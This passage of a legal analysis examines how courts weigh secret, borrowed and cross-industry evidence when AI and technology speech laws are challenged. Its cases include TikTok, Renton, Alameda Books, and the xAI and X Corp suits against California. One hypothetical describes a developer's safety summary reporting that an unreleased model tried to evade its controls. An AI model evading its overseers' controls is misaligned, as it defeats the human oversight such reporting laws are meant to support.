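The public record that satisfied the Supreme Court in *TikTok* was only part of what the government had offered. When the Justice Department defended the law in the D.C. Circuit in the summer of 2024, it filed a redacted brief and asked to submit the full version *ex parte*, so that the judges could see it but the challengers could not. TikTok said the department wanted to keep more than 15 percent of its brief and 30 percent of its evidence secret, David Shepardson reported for Reuters.

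The Justice Department redacted its brief most heavily on the points the parties disputed most. In *The TikTok Case Will Be Determined by What's Behind the Government's Black Lines*, Berman and Rozenshtein (2024) found that redactions covered nearly half of the brief's section on national security. A subsection on why China might use TikTok in its cyber operations had only three short readable paragraphs. In many places, Berman and Rozenshtein could not tell even in general terms what the redacted evidence was supposed to prove, so TikTok could not look for evidence to rebut it.

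The classified material probably did not include proof that China had misused TikTok. TikTok's *Petitioners Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024) pointed out that the government had repeatedly admitted having no such evidence. In its Supreme Court brief, the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) said only that the classified record described "the threat landscape in more detail." That sounds like more evidence of the kind already public, about what China wanted and could do.

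TikTok asked the D.C. Circuit to refuse the secret filings or else appoint a special master, an outside official who would examine them and advise the court. The court let the government file the material but wrote that its decision rested solely on the public filings, and it denied the request for a special master as moot. The U.S. Supreme Court said in a footnote that it too had relied on the public record, without reference to the classified evidence.

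Neither court decided whether the government may ever use secret evidence in a free speech case, because both thought the public evidence was enough. A court would have to decide that question if the public evidence were weaker.

### Justice Gorsuch's objection

Only Justice Gorsuch of the U.S. Supreme Court said more. He wrote that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns" and that the justices had "no business" considering it in this case. He took his main principle from *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), a case about an aeronautical engineer who lost his security clearance.

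William Greene was the general manager of a company that built equipment for the armed forces. In 1951 a military board revoked his clearance because of reports that he had associated with Communists. Greene told a review board that these people were friends of his former wife, and he won his clearance back. In 1953 the Secretary of the Navy barred him from Navy secrets again, this time without a hearing, and the company had to let him go. When he finally got another hearing, officials read him accusations from people they would not name. One old friend had supposedly said that Greene was under the influence of his wife's "wild theories." Greene could not question any of his accusers. The board members normally did not know who the accusers were either, and relied on investigators' summaries.

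In *Greene*, Chief Justice Warren wrote that when the government seriously injures someone, and the reasonableness of its action depends on facts, it must disclose its evidence so that the person can try to show it is untrue. But the Court decided the case on the narrower ground that neither the president nor Congress had explicitly authorized the Defense Department to take away people's livelihoods using evidence they could not see. *Greene* is therefore weaker authority for a constitutional rule than its strong language about fairness suggests. Gorsuch seems to have recognized this, since he put "usually" before his quotation from the case.

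A state defending an AI law would add that *Greene* concerned adjudicative facts, one man's friends and opinions, while the danger of AI models is a legislative fact, which judges may research more freely. TikTok had a better claim to *Greene*'s protection than most AI developers would, because Congress named the company in the statute. A developer challenging the law could answer that a judge who researches legislative facts normally cites something the losing side can read and criticize afterward, and that a law covering only a handful of companies differs little from one that names them.

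### The case for secrecy and the case against it

According to Berman and Rozenshtein, the Justice Department defended its redactions to the D.C. Circuit mainly by arguing that federal law forbids the public disclosure of classified information and that the court had accepted secret filings many times before. If judges ignored all secret evidence, the government might have to expose its intelligence sources to defend a law against foreign spying.

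The practical reason is even stronger for some evidence about AI. Suppose a government laboratory finds that a model gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent. Anyone checking that finding needs to see the instructions, but a state that published them would spread the danger its law was meant to prevent.

TikTok replied that it could not correct mistakes in evidence it could not see, and said it had already found several in the public part of the government's case. For example, the government had described TikTok's owner as a Chinese company, while TikTok said the owner was a Cayman Islands holding company that belonged mostly to global investors. TikTok also denied that it collected users' precise locations. Berman and Rozenshtein did not take a side on these disputes, but worried that nobody could point out a similar mistake in the secret part to the judge, especially since the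 law sent the case straight to an appeals court without a trial.

They also warned that later courts would struggle to apply a precedent whose facts were hidden. This would be a serious problem with AI, because a judge deciding whether a new model is as dangerous as the one in an earlier case would have to know what the earlier model could do.

The Pentagon Papers litigation shows that a court can keep evidence from the public while letting the challenger see it. In June 1971 the government sued *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* to stop them from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. In *U.S. v. Washington Post Co* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed the parties to file sensitive parts of their arguments under seal. A day later, in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), it refused to hold part of the oral argument in private, although three justices would have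 allowed it.

Solicitor General Erwin Griswold's secret brief in the Pentagon Papers case identified 11 items whose disclosure he said would do irreparable damage to national security, according to the National Security Archive, which has posted the brief online. But the newspapers already had copies of much of the classified history, and a Supreme Court transcript shows that they filed closed briefs of their own. They could therefore answer Griswold point by point, and they won, 6–3. In 1989 Griswold wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication. The case is a good reason to let someone with the opposite interest check secret filings, though one case cannot show that officials usually exaggerate in them.

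### What each procedure lets a challenger contest

Gorsuch thought there might be a way to use classified evidence while giving the other side a fair chance to answer it, and suggested that Congress or the committee that drafts court rules look into the question. Courts already have several partial solutions.

The simplest way to use secret evidence is for the judge to read it alone. The challenger can argue about whether the judge should look at it, but cannot dispute anything in it. The Ninth Circuit did this when Twitter wanted to publish more detail about the government's surveillance orders. As Berman and Rozenshtein recount, the court said its analysis of narrow tailoring depended "principally" on classified material it could not describe. This is the best precedent for a government that wants to win a First Amendment case with secret evidence. But Twitter was asking to publish the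 information the government said was secret, so the court could hardly have judged the danger of disclosure without seeing it. That reason does not apply to an AI developer that objects to publishing a safety framework, because the developer is not asking to disclose the government's secrets.

An unclassified summary lets the challenger dispute more of the evidence. If the developer learns from it that a model helped testers complete a particular step in making a pathogen, the developer can argue that the step is easy, or that textbooks explain it just as well. It still cannot check whether the testers graded the answers correctly. In criminal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets prosecutors substitute a summary only if the defendant can make substantially the same defense with it. The act would not apply to a developer's challenge, which would be a civil suit.

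The government can also let the challenger's lawyers read the evidence once they have security clearances. Lawyers for detainees at Guantánamo Bay have worked this way. These lawyers can attack the evidence, including its sources and methods, but generally cannot discuss it with their clients. That would be a severe handicap in a case about AI, because the developer's own engineers are often the people best able to find a flaw in a test. The lawyers would need an outside expert with a clearance, and the government decides who gets a clearance.

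Appointing a special master does not necessarily let the challenger contest the secret evidence. TikTok wanted a district judge, acting as special master, to assess both the secret filings and the government's need for secrecy, and to recommend protections for TikTok. The judge might have found that the government could safely release or summarize some of the material. The drawback was delay, since the court would probably have had to suspend the law in the meantime. Berman and Rozenshtein thought the delay might be worth it in such an important case.

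No general rule requires a court to use any of these in a First Amendment case, but the Ninth Circuit has required something similar elsewhere. In 2012 it held that the Treasury Department violated an Oregon charity's right to due process by freezing its assets partly on the basis of classified evidence, without considering whether to offer a summary or let a lawyer with a security clearance see the material. The charity still lost on that point because the court concluded that better procedures would not have changed the result.

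### When the secret belongs to a company

Some evidence about dangerous AI is classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting. Congress could hold a closed hearing on results like these. California cannot declassify them or make the agency hand them over, so it might be able to show a judge only a federal official's public statement that the results were worrying. The developer would fairly call that a conclusion without evidence. If the agency had tested the developer's own model, the developer might know more about the results than the state.

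Much other evidence is secret only because it belongs to a company. Courts routinely handle trade secrets, usually with a protective order that lets the other side's outside lawyers and experts, but not its employees, see the documents. This is much better for a challenger than most procedures for classified evidence, because the challenger's experts can examine how a test worked and look for errors.

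SB 53 requires large frontier developers to periodically send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, which can include unreleased models. These summaries give the state evidence that the public cannot get through a records request.

Suppose a developer sues, and California responds with the developer's own summary, which reports that an unreleased model tried to evade its controls. The developer cannot complain of secret evidence, because it wrote the document. The judge could seal the summary, but that would hide it only from the public. The developer would have to dispute what the result means. It might argue, for example, that the model was unfinished and never had the safeguards of a commercial product. That would be a good answer to a claim about what customers might do with the model, but a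 poor one to a claim about the risks of using it inside the company.

California would find it harder to use a summary from a different developer. The plaintiff's experts could read it under a protective order, but they would want the underlying test data, which the state may not have. The Florida Bar won with only a summary of its studies, but its challengers had not refuted that summary. A developer could try to refute California's with its own test results. Companies might also write vaguer summaries if they expected the state to use them in court.

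Published safety reports can also have gaps, because SB 53 allows developers to redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that does so must describe the type of information it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. California could therefore ask a court to order the developer to produce the redacted material. A legislature that had only the redacted report could still rely on the company's admissions in it, but would have trouble judging how serious they were.

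Lawmakers should be more careful when a company volunteers alarming results in private, because the company may want rules that would hurt its competitors. Outsiders could check much of the broadcasters' testimony in *Turner II*, but they cannot verify a confidential test of an unreleased model unless the company lets one of them repeat it.

### Can a legislature rely on what most members never saw?

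TikTok argued that the D.C. Circuit should reject the classified evidence because it was not in the legislative record. Berman and Rozenshtein found this unconvincing, since Congress had received many classified briefings before it voted. But it was hard for anyone else to know what they contained. In its *Notice of Filing Classified Transcript Ex Parte and Filing Amended Redacted Transcript* (2024), the U.S. Department of Justice gave the public a redacted transcript of a closed House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing and offered the judges a fuller one. Even the judges' copy left out the classified testimony of employees of the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The department said it knew of no civil case in which a court had received such testimony.

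Instead, the department assured the court that its sworn statements from the two agencies drew on the same intelligence that officials had used to brief Congress. That may well have been true, but the judges had no way to check. If the public record had been too weak to support the law, they would have had to take the department's word for part of what Congress knew.

Critics said that Congress had not explained itself in public either. In its petition to the D.C. Circuit, TikTok (2024) complained that Congress had acted "without a single legislative finding." FIRE and several other free speech groups told the Supreme Court in *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* that no official public record substantiated a serious problem. That was an overstatement, given the House committee's report and the sworn statements the government had partly released. But Congress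 could have avoided much of the argument by putting its main conclusions in the statute and keeping only the sources secret.

Requiring every member to have read the evidence would be unrealistic. Few members of Congress can have read the whole record behind the Cable Act, and legislatures have committees so that most members don't have to. Secret evidence is different because any member could have read the cable evidence, and an opponent of the bill could have quoted it in debate. A court could reasonably say that a legislature relied on secret material if a committee had studied it, told the other members what it concluded, and given them a chance to read it themselves. The court could not reasonably say so if only the bill's sponsor or a few executive officials had seen it.

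State legislatures would find this harder than Congress does, because members of Congress can generally receive classified information by virtue of their office and state legislators have no such right. There is also a timing problem with the confidential summaries under SB 53. They did not exist when California passed the law in 2025, and the Supreme Court has no clear rule on whether a government can defend a law with evidence that emerged after it passed. If California wanted to rely on the summaries for a new law, a committee could read them in a closed session and then publish findings specific enough for a developer to dispute.

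## Can a state rely on evidence gathered elsewhere?

Few state legislatures can test an AI model themselves, so most will rely on what other governments and scientists have published. The leading cases on using evidence from elsewhere concern adult cinemas and bookstores. Cities restricted these businesses because of their supposed effects on the neighborhood, such as crime and falling property values, which courts call secondary effects.

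### Renton and Seattle

In 1980 the mayor of Renton, Washington, just south of Seattle, suggested that the city council consider zoning rules for adult entertainment, although Renton had no adult businesses at the time. A committee held hearings and reviewed the experience of Seattle and other cities. In 1981 the council prohibited adult cinemas within 1,000 feet of homes, churches and parks, and within a mile of schools. Two companies then bought downtown theaters to show adult films and sued the city.

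The Ninth Circuit called Renton's justification "conclusory and speculative" because no study dealt with the city's own problems. The Supreme Court reversed in *Renton v. Playtime Theatres, Inc.* (1986). Justice Rehnquist wrote that a city does not have to conduct new studies if it relies on evidence from other cities that is "reasonably believed to be relevant" to its problem. Renton could even rely on a description of Seattle's evidence in a Washington Supreme Court opinion. Seattle had chosen a different kind of zoning, but Rehnquist thought this cast no doubt on the harm Seattle had found.

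Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that Renton had never reviewed the other cities' studies. The city had kept no record of the testimony at its hearings, and it did not say until after the lawsuit began that it had relied on the Seattle opinion. He warned that a city could always find another city's ordinance to cite.

*Renton* helps a state that wants to prevent a first event, because the city acted before it had any adult cinemas. But Renton relied on evidence from Seattle, which did have adult cinemas and where a court had found that they harmed the surrounding area. No state has had an AI catastrophe, so other states can only borrow evidence about the steps that might lead to one.

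### The shifting burden in *Alameda Books*

Los Angeles did its own study in 1977. Hollywood had the city's largest concentration of adult businesses, and according to police figures, robberies rose 3 times faster and prostitution 15 times faster there than in the city as a whole between 1965 and 1975. City planners also looked for an effect on property values, but the results were inconclusive. The city first required adult businesses to keep 1,000 feet apart, then in 1983 prohibited more than one in the same building. It counted a bookstore with video booths as two businesses, and two such stores sued.

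The Ninth Circuit ruled for the stores because the 1977 study had treated each combined store as a single business, so it could not show what the booths added to crime. The Supreme Court reversed 5 to 4, without a majority opinion. Justice O'Connor, writing for four justices in *Los Angeles v. Alameda Books, Inc.* (2002), thought the city could reasonably infer that several adult operations under one roof draw the same crowds as several stores on one street, much as the departments of a department store do. In her view, the city did not have to disprove every other explanation of the figures.

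O'Connor described how the two sides should contest the evidence:

1. The city offers evidence that fairly supports its reasoning. It cannot "get away with shoddy data or reasoning."
2. The challenger must cast direct doubt on the city's case, either by showing that the evidence does not support the city's reasoning or by producing evidence that disputes its facts. If the challenger does neither, the city has met its burden.
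3. If the challenger succeeds, the city must add evidence that renews support for its theory.

The two stores had not reached the third step. They had complained that the study did not prove the city's theory but offered no data against it.

Justice David Souter, in dissent, thought the city had no evidence for the particular rule it was defending. Nothing in the study suggested that a combined store standing alone caused crime, and splitting it up would leave the city with two adult businesses instead of one. He also warned courts against accepting common sense in place of data that a city could easily collect. For example, the city's study had not confirmed the common assumption that clusters of adult businesses lowered property values. O'Connor answered that a city trying a new solution cannot already have data on how well it works.

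Justice Kennedy cast the fifth vote. In his opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, he agreed that a city needs "very little evidence" at the outset, but said O'Connor had not asked how the law would affect speech. He imagined two neighboring stores that together attract 100 customers a day, enough to attract thieves too. If the stores moved apart, each might draw 49 customers and no thieves, so crime would fall sharply while nearly all the speech would remain. But if one store closed, the city would have reduced crime by suppressing speech in the same proportion, which Kennedy said it may not do.

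### When borrowed evidence fails

In *City of Erie v. Pap's A.M.* (2000), two years before *Alameda Books*, Souter accepted that Erie, Pennsylvania, could use other governments' records to support its ban on public nudity, as long as their experience was "germane" and the city had "actually relied upon" it. Erie had modeled the ban, which covered nude dancing, on a statute that the Court had upheld in *Barnes v. Glen Theatre* (1991). The Court ruled for Erie, but Souter wanted to send the case back for evidence.

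Erie had done little to meet that standard. Its ordinance asserted without evidence that nude dancing had harmful effects. One councilor had mentioned an increase in sex crimes, at the end of a list of complaints that included free condoms in schools and drive-by shootings. The city's citation of *Barnes* did not help, because the justices in that case had not required evidence either. Souter, who had voted to uphold the statute in *Barnes*, now admitted that he should have demanded more evidence and attributed his mistake to ignorance.

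Souter wrote only for himself in *Pap's*. *Secondary Effects and Public Morality*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy, suggests nearly the opposite, that by the time of *Alameda Books* the Court may have demanded too much evidence. But the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, has been closer to Souter's view. According to Iowa State University Extension's *Illinois village must produce some evidence of negative secondary effects*, the village of Dix argued that it needed no evidence for its nudity ban because it had copied the language from bans that courts had approved, but, as the article's title indicates, it still had to produce some.

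In a long dispute over adult bookstores in Indianapolis, the same court rejected studies from elsewhere. In 2003 the city ordered these stores to close on Sundays and between midnight and 10 a.m. on other days. It also extended its rules to any store where adult materials made up at least 25 percent of space, stock or revenue. In *Annex Books, Inc. v. City of Indianapolis* (2009), Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the city could use findings from Milwaukee or Memphis. But the city's studies concerned businesses with live shows or private viewing booths, and three of the four plaintiffs had neither. The studies also concerned laws that spaced businesses apart instead of closing them at night. Easterbrook treated Kennedy's opinion in *Alameda Books* as controlling and sent the case back for a hearing.

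Indianapolis then offered one article, which found that crime fell in Sioux City, Iowa, after the city dispersed stores that sold adult materials for use at home. Those stores were more like the plaintiffs' businesses, but Indianapolis had limited stores' hours, not dispersed them. In a second *Annex Books* decision (2010), the Seventh Circuit reasoned that dispersing stores might spread out the cash-carrying customers who attract robbers, while shorter hours might concentrate them. The article also had not controlled for other changes, such as taverns opening or closing. The bookstores showed that arrests near them had not fallen under the new hours. Their figures were small and they had done no statistical analysis, but the court let a preliminary injunction stand. It struck down the closing hours in 2014, as IMLA's *Seventh Circuit* (2014) reported.

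*Renton* and *Annex Books* seem to disagree about whether a city can rely on evidence from a place with a different law, but they are easier to reconcile given what each city was trying to prove. Renton used Seattle's experience to prove that adult cinemas caused harm, which did not depend on Seattle's choice of remedy. Indianapolis was also trying to prove that its own remedy worked, and a study of a different remedy could not show that.

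### A copied AI law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's and New York's frontier AI laws. It also requires annual independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The Senate's text has no legislative findings between its title and its definitions, but another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, began with them. Findings at the front of a law make it easier to show what the legislature relied on.

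Suppose Wisconsin copies the Illinois act. At a hearing, its legislators receive a California expert report on frontier AI and an international scientific assessment of AI risks. A developer sues, and the court follows *Alameda Books*.

Wisconsin should get past the first step if both documents discuss the dangers in the statute, even though the research came from elsewhere. A developer generally offers the same model in Wisconsin and California, so tests of that model should be at least as relevant to Wisconsin as evidence about Seattle's neighborhoods was to Renton. The international assessment might mostly summarize other people's research, but so did the court opinion that Renton used.

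The developer could then challenge several parts of the state's case, starting with whether any legislator had read the documents. Souter would want proof that they had influenced the law. A hearing transcript in which legislators questioned the reports' authors would meet that demand, but a list of citations that lawyers compiled after the suit began would not.

The developer could also compare the documents with each duty in the law. If the California report dealt only with disclosure, it would offer as little support for Wisconsin's audit requirement as the Sioux City study did for closing hours. Audits might still be a good idea, but the state would need other evidence to justify requiring them.

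A difference between the tested models and the regulated ones could also matter. If researchers had removed a model's safeguards before testing it, the developer would argue that the results did not describe its product. Wisconsin could answer that safeguards sometimes fail. That answer seems stronger than anything Indianapolis could say about bookstores without booths, though evidence of how often safeguards fail would strengthen it.

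Souter's dissent in *Alameda Books* suggests a less obvious attack. Los Angeles had also cited a North Carolina case about unsanitary conditions and sexual activity inside video booths. Souter doubted that the same conditions existed in Los Angeles, which already required booths to be well lit and prohibited doors on them. A developer could similarly argue that evidence from before California's law took effect is out of date, because developers now publish safety frameworks to comply with that law, and ask what another state's law would add. Wisconsin could reply that it wants its own power to enforce the duties, that California might repeal its law, and that publishing the same framework again costs a developer very little.

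As under *Turner II*, disagreement among scientists would probably not defeat the state. The developer would do better to present its own data, such as a controlled trial in which people using its model were no better at planning an attack than people using a search engine. Wisconsin would then have to respond with evidence, perhaps newer tests or testimony about flaws in the trial. O'Connor's third step expressly lets a government add to its record during the lawsuit, so it supports using later research more clearly than anything in *Turner II* does.

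Because Wisconsin would be copying an existing law, it would also have a weaker excuse for lacking data on whether the law works. O'Connor's point about new solutions applies to the first state to try one. California's law has applied since January 2026, so a court could expect a later state to find out what happened there. Indianapolis had trouble partly because its own experience was available and did not help its case. For catastrophes, though, a state could learn only about intermediate results, such as whether developers changed their testing or reported more incidents.

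Kennedy's question about speech is easy to answer for some of the law's duties and very hard for others. A duty to publish a framework adds speech, though the developer would object to being forced to speak. A rule against answering certain questions about pathogens would reduce danger by stopping the speech itself, which the developer would compare to closing a bookstore to prevent robberies.

### Do these cases apply outside adult businesses?

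In *Renton*, the Court treated a law about a type of film as content-neutral because the city was concerned with secondary effects. The Court described this approach as applying "at least" to businesses that sell sexually explicit materials, and Brennan read the decision as limited to them. Even if the approach reaches further, it is hard to apply to the danger that a model will explain how to make a weapon. Kennedy described secondary effects as unrelated to the speech's impact on its audience, but weapon instructions are dangerous because the audience may follow them.

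The rule about borrowed evidence is separate and should apply beyond adult businesses. In *Pap's*, Souter based his evidence requirement on *Turner*, *Edenfield* and *Shrink Missouri*, none of which involved adult businesses. In *Went For It*, a case about lawyers' letters to accident victims, O'Connor cited *Renton* when she said that governments may justify speech restrictions with studies from other places. A court applying intermediate scrutiny to an AI law would therefore probably let a state use research from another state or country.

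The court is less certain to adopt O'Connor's shifting burden. She justified deference partly by reasoning that a city council understands local problems better than judges do, and Wisconsin's legislators have no such advantage with frontier AI. But the Supreme Court in *TikTok* also faulted the challengers for not showing that the government's inference was unreasonable, which is close to asking them to cast doubt on it.

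### Nuclear power, aviation and tobacco

Supporters of AI laws often cite other industries. When Illinois enacted its law, House sponsor Daniel Didech said that the government had responded to automobiles, electricity and air travel by building safeguards, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. This is a reasonable argument for regulating AI, but it is not evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. Knowing that planes crash because of weather, worn parts and pilots' mistakes doesn't help a court determine whether a language model can help somebody make a virus.

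Courts allow some comparisons between different businesses. In *Barnes*, Souter let the state use evidence about adult theaters to support its claim that nude dancing would have the same effects, and O'Connor cited this with approval in *Alameda Books*. But the Seventh Circuit would not let Indianapolis use evidence about viewing booths against ordinary bookstores. Nuclear reactors and AI models have much less in common than those businesses do, so a state that compared them would have to identify a shared cause of harm.

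Comparisons are more useful when a state tries to show that its law would work. If confidential incident reports helped airlines find dangerous faults before they caused crashes, that would be some evidence that such reports could help AI developers too. The developer would reply that investigators usually understand why an aircraft part failed, while nobody may be able to explain why a model behaved as it did. The state would have a stronger case if it explained how people would use an AI incident report, for example to warn other developers about a method of evading safeguards.

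Nuclear inspections offer a similar comparison for AI audits, because outside inspectors can notice problems that a plant's operator has missed or ignored. But nuclear inspectors can check equipment against established engineering standards. If AI auditors have no comparable way to tell whether a model is safe, the nuclear example supports auditing in general much more than it supports any particular audit.

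The tobacco example is most relevant to whether companies will disclose bad news voluntarily. Cigarette companies publicly denied dangers that their own researchers knew about, which supports the general claim that a company may hide evidence that would hurt sales. But to show that AI developers were hiding risks, a state would need evidence about those developers, such as internal memos like the ones in *Turner*. Without that, the tobacco example might still count as part of the "sound reasoning" that the *Turner I* plurality mentioned as an alternative to empirical support. A court would be more likely to accept it for a modest disclosure duty than for a limit on a model's output.

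## How have courts weighed the evidence behind recent technology laws?

Since 2024, courts have ruled on several state laws about AI, social media and pornography websites. Most of these laws rest on a claim that a technology harms people, usually children. Judges have mostly asked what kind of speech a law affects and how well the law fits its purpose, and have spent little time on whether the harm is real.

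### xAI's suit over training data

xAI sued California on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The law's "high-level" summaries of training data must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information.

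Judge Bernal refused to suspend the law, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* quotes. xAI argued that California was really trying to influence what AI models say, citing a statement in the legislative materials about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases." Bernal gave this little weight because the words came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. He thought the law helped customers compare products, for example by telling them whether a model had trained on medical data. For that reason, he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied *Central Hudson*.

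The judge accepted the government's interest in giving consumers information to judge AI models, though he noted that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest. He relied on common sense to conclude that the summaries would serve that interest, writing that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use them to evaluate a model. But he did not hold that the law was valid. He saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, for example if later evidence showed that the summaries were of little use.

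The lack of evidence hurt xAI more than California at this early stage. Although the state has the burden of justifying its law, Bernal ruled against xAI because he had too little information to conclude that the company would probably win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. A developer that wants to block a safety-framework law before trial should therefore bring its own evidence, perhaps about what the framework would reveal to competitors.

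On appeal, California has defended AB 2013 as a way to give the public transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A similar argument would suit SB 53, because most people hurt by an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's customers. But the argument could be risky, because Bernal avoided strict scrutiny by connecting AB 2013 to what customers buy, and a law that mainly informs the general public has a weaker connection to any sale.

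### Why the judge did not use the easier test

California would have had an easier case under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. It did not require the state to survey the public first, because the advertisement was obviously likely to mislead readers.

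The *Zauderer* test still requires some evidence. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court struck down a California law that made unlicensed pregnancy centers post notices saying they had no license. The Court said a required disclosure must remedy a harm that is "potentially real not purely hypothetical," and it found that California had nothing to suggest that women misunderstood what the centers were. "Potentially real" seems a lower standard than the one in *Edenfield*. A state could probably meet it with good evidence of what AI models can do, but a developer would argue that a catastrophe nobody has seen is purely hypothetical.

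Bernal said he might be inclined to find AB 2013's disclosures factual and uncontroversial, as *Zauderer* requires. But he declined to rely on that test because the Supreme Court has rarely applied it outside misleading advertising, and AB 2013 is even further from that setting.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups, asks the Ninth Circuit to use the easier test. The brief compares training-data summaries to ingredient lists, and notes that xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients when they argued that it was a trade secret. Its best argument rests on a 2019 decision in which the Ninth Circuit held that *Zauderer* also covers disclosures that do not prevent deception. That precedent seems to answer Bernal's concern, unless the Supreme Court narrows the test. When the group filed its brief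 in July 2026, a stay request in *Stolfi* was pending before the Supreme Court. The Ninth Circuit had taken a broad view of commercial speech in that case, which concerned drug companies' reports to the government.

The requirement that a disclosure be "uncontroversial" can also make scientific disagreement count against the state. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the 2019 decision upheld a warning about cell phone radiation despite disagreement about the danger. But courts later struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disputed those risks. Expert disagreement that would not defeat the government under *Turner II* may therefore disqualify a required warning from the lenient test.

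This would be a serious problem for a law that made developers announce that their models could cause a catastrophe, but it is less of one for SB 53, which lets developers describe their precautions in their own words.

### Reports that reveal a company's opinions

In 2022 California passed AB 587, which required large social media companies to send the state a report twice a year. Each company had to say whether and how its terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. It also had to give statistics on posts in those categories. A company that left out or misstated important information could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day. A trial judge upheld the law under *Zauderer*, reasoning that it only required companies to describe their existing policies.

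The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). Judge Milan Smith accepted that California reasonably had an interest in transparency, but asked "transparency into what?" He reasoned that a company explaining what it counts as hate speech or misinformation is giving its opinion on a fraught political question. Smith did not think customers' interest in that opinion made it commercial speech, because customers might also want to know the political affiliations of a company's managers, and a state could not easily force the company to reveal those.

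He therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the law probably required more than necessary. For example, it could have required a company to say whether it moderated a category of content without making the company define that category. California had not argued that the law could pass this test. Evidence that online hate or disinformation causes harm would not have helped the state, because its stated goal was to inform consumers, and the court thought a less demanding law could do that.

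The decision left some room for other disclosure laws. Smith said a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies may be commercial speech, and the court did not decide whether California could require companies to disclose the text of their terms. In defending SB 53, California would compare a safety framework to those policies, since it describes what a developer does. A developer challenging the law would answer that the state chose the subject, catastrophic risk, just as it chose the categories in AB 587. The developer would also cite the Ninth Circuit's decision on reports about risks to children. NetChoice, the technology trade group that brought that case, says the court agreed in March 2026 that most of the same children's law was unconstitutional.

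A framework contains both facts about the company, such as "We test each model for help with biological weapons before release," and judgments, such as "the remaining risk is acceptable." Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed question. A state that followed this advice would be more likely to avoid strict scrutiny, but it would learn less about how a developer decides a model is safe enough to release.

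### Warnings that the state writes

California's AB 56 goes further than AB 587 because the state itself writes the message. The law requires social media platforms to display a warning, citing the Surgeon General, that social media is associated with significant mental health harms and has not been proven safe for young users. NetChoice challenged the law in October 2026 (Bilyk, 2026, *No 1st Amend exception for CA*), arguing that California cannot make private services "act as a mouthpiece" for the government (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*).

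NetChoice has brought similar suits elsewhere. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges a Minnesota law that requires a warning every time a user opens a site. Foster's *NetChoice Sues New York* (2026) announced another suit on November 13. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes that a court has already blocked a comparable law in Colorado.

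The two sides disagree about whether such warnings are factual. In *The Right Not to Speak*, Calvert (2026) calls them subjective government warnings about "supposed" dangers. In *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office calls Colorado's warnings "fact-based notices" and says excessive use makes young people more susceptible to depression, anxiety and self-harm.

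The statement that a product "has not been proven safe" can be literally true even if the product is harmless, and the Ninth Circuit does not treat a literally true statement as factual if it is misleading. If a state required a similar label on AI models, the label would be accurate, because nobody has proved that they are safe, but it would tell readers only that the question is open.

### Age checks for pornography

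A 2023 Texas law requires a website to verify that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law six to three. Justice Thomas reasoned that minors have no right to see this material and that states may therefore check visitors' ages. He considered the burden on adults only incidental, so he applied intermediate scrutiny, using the test from *Turner II*.

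Thomas described at length how smartphones and streaming had made pornography easier to find. One site added 1.36 million hours of video in 2019. These facts were good evidence that children could reach the material, but they did not show that it harmed them. Thomas did not require new psychological research on harm, because the Court had long treated shielding children from sexual material as an important, and perhaps compelling, interest.

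The Court demanded more proof in the violent video game case mainly because minors have a right to violent games and there was no tradition of keeping such games from them. A state regulating AI would be closer to Texas's position if it could show that its law mainly restricts unprotected speech, such as help that a company knowingly gives to a particular criminal. A requirement to publish a safety framework is not a restriction of that kind.

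The challengers also argued that the law covered too little, because a child could find the same images through a search engine or on a site just below the one-third threshold. Thomas answered that Texas could reasonably consider sites with a higher proportion of sexual material worse for children. A state could defend a computing threshold in an AI law in the same way, but it would still need some reason to think that models above the threshold are usually more dangerous.

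Justice Kagan, in dissent, would have applied strict scrutiny, though she thought the Texas law might survive it. The law also required sites to post warnings about pornography's effects on health. A federal appeals court had blocked that requirement as compelled speech, and the Supreme Court did not review it.

### Feeds, notifications and likes

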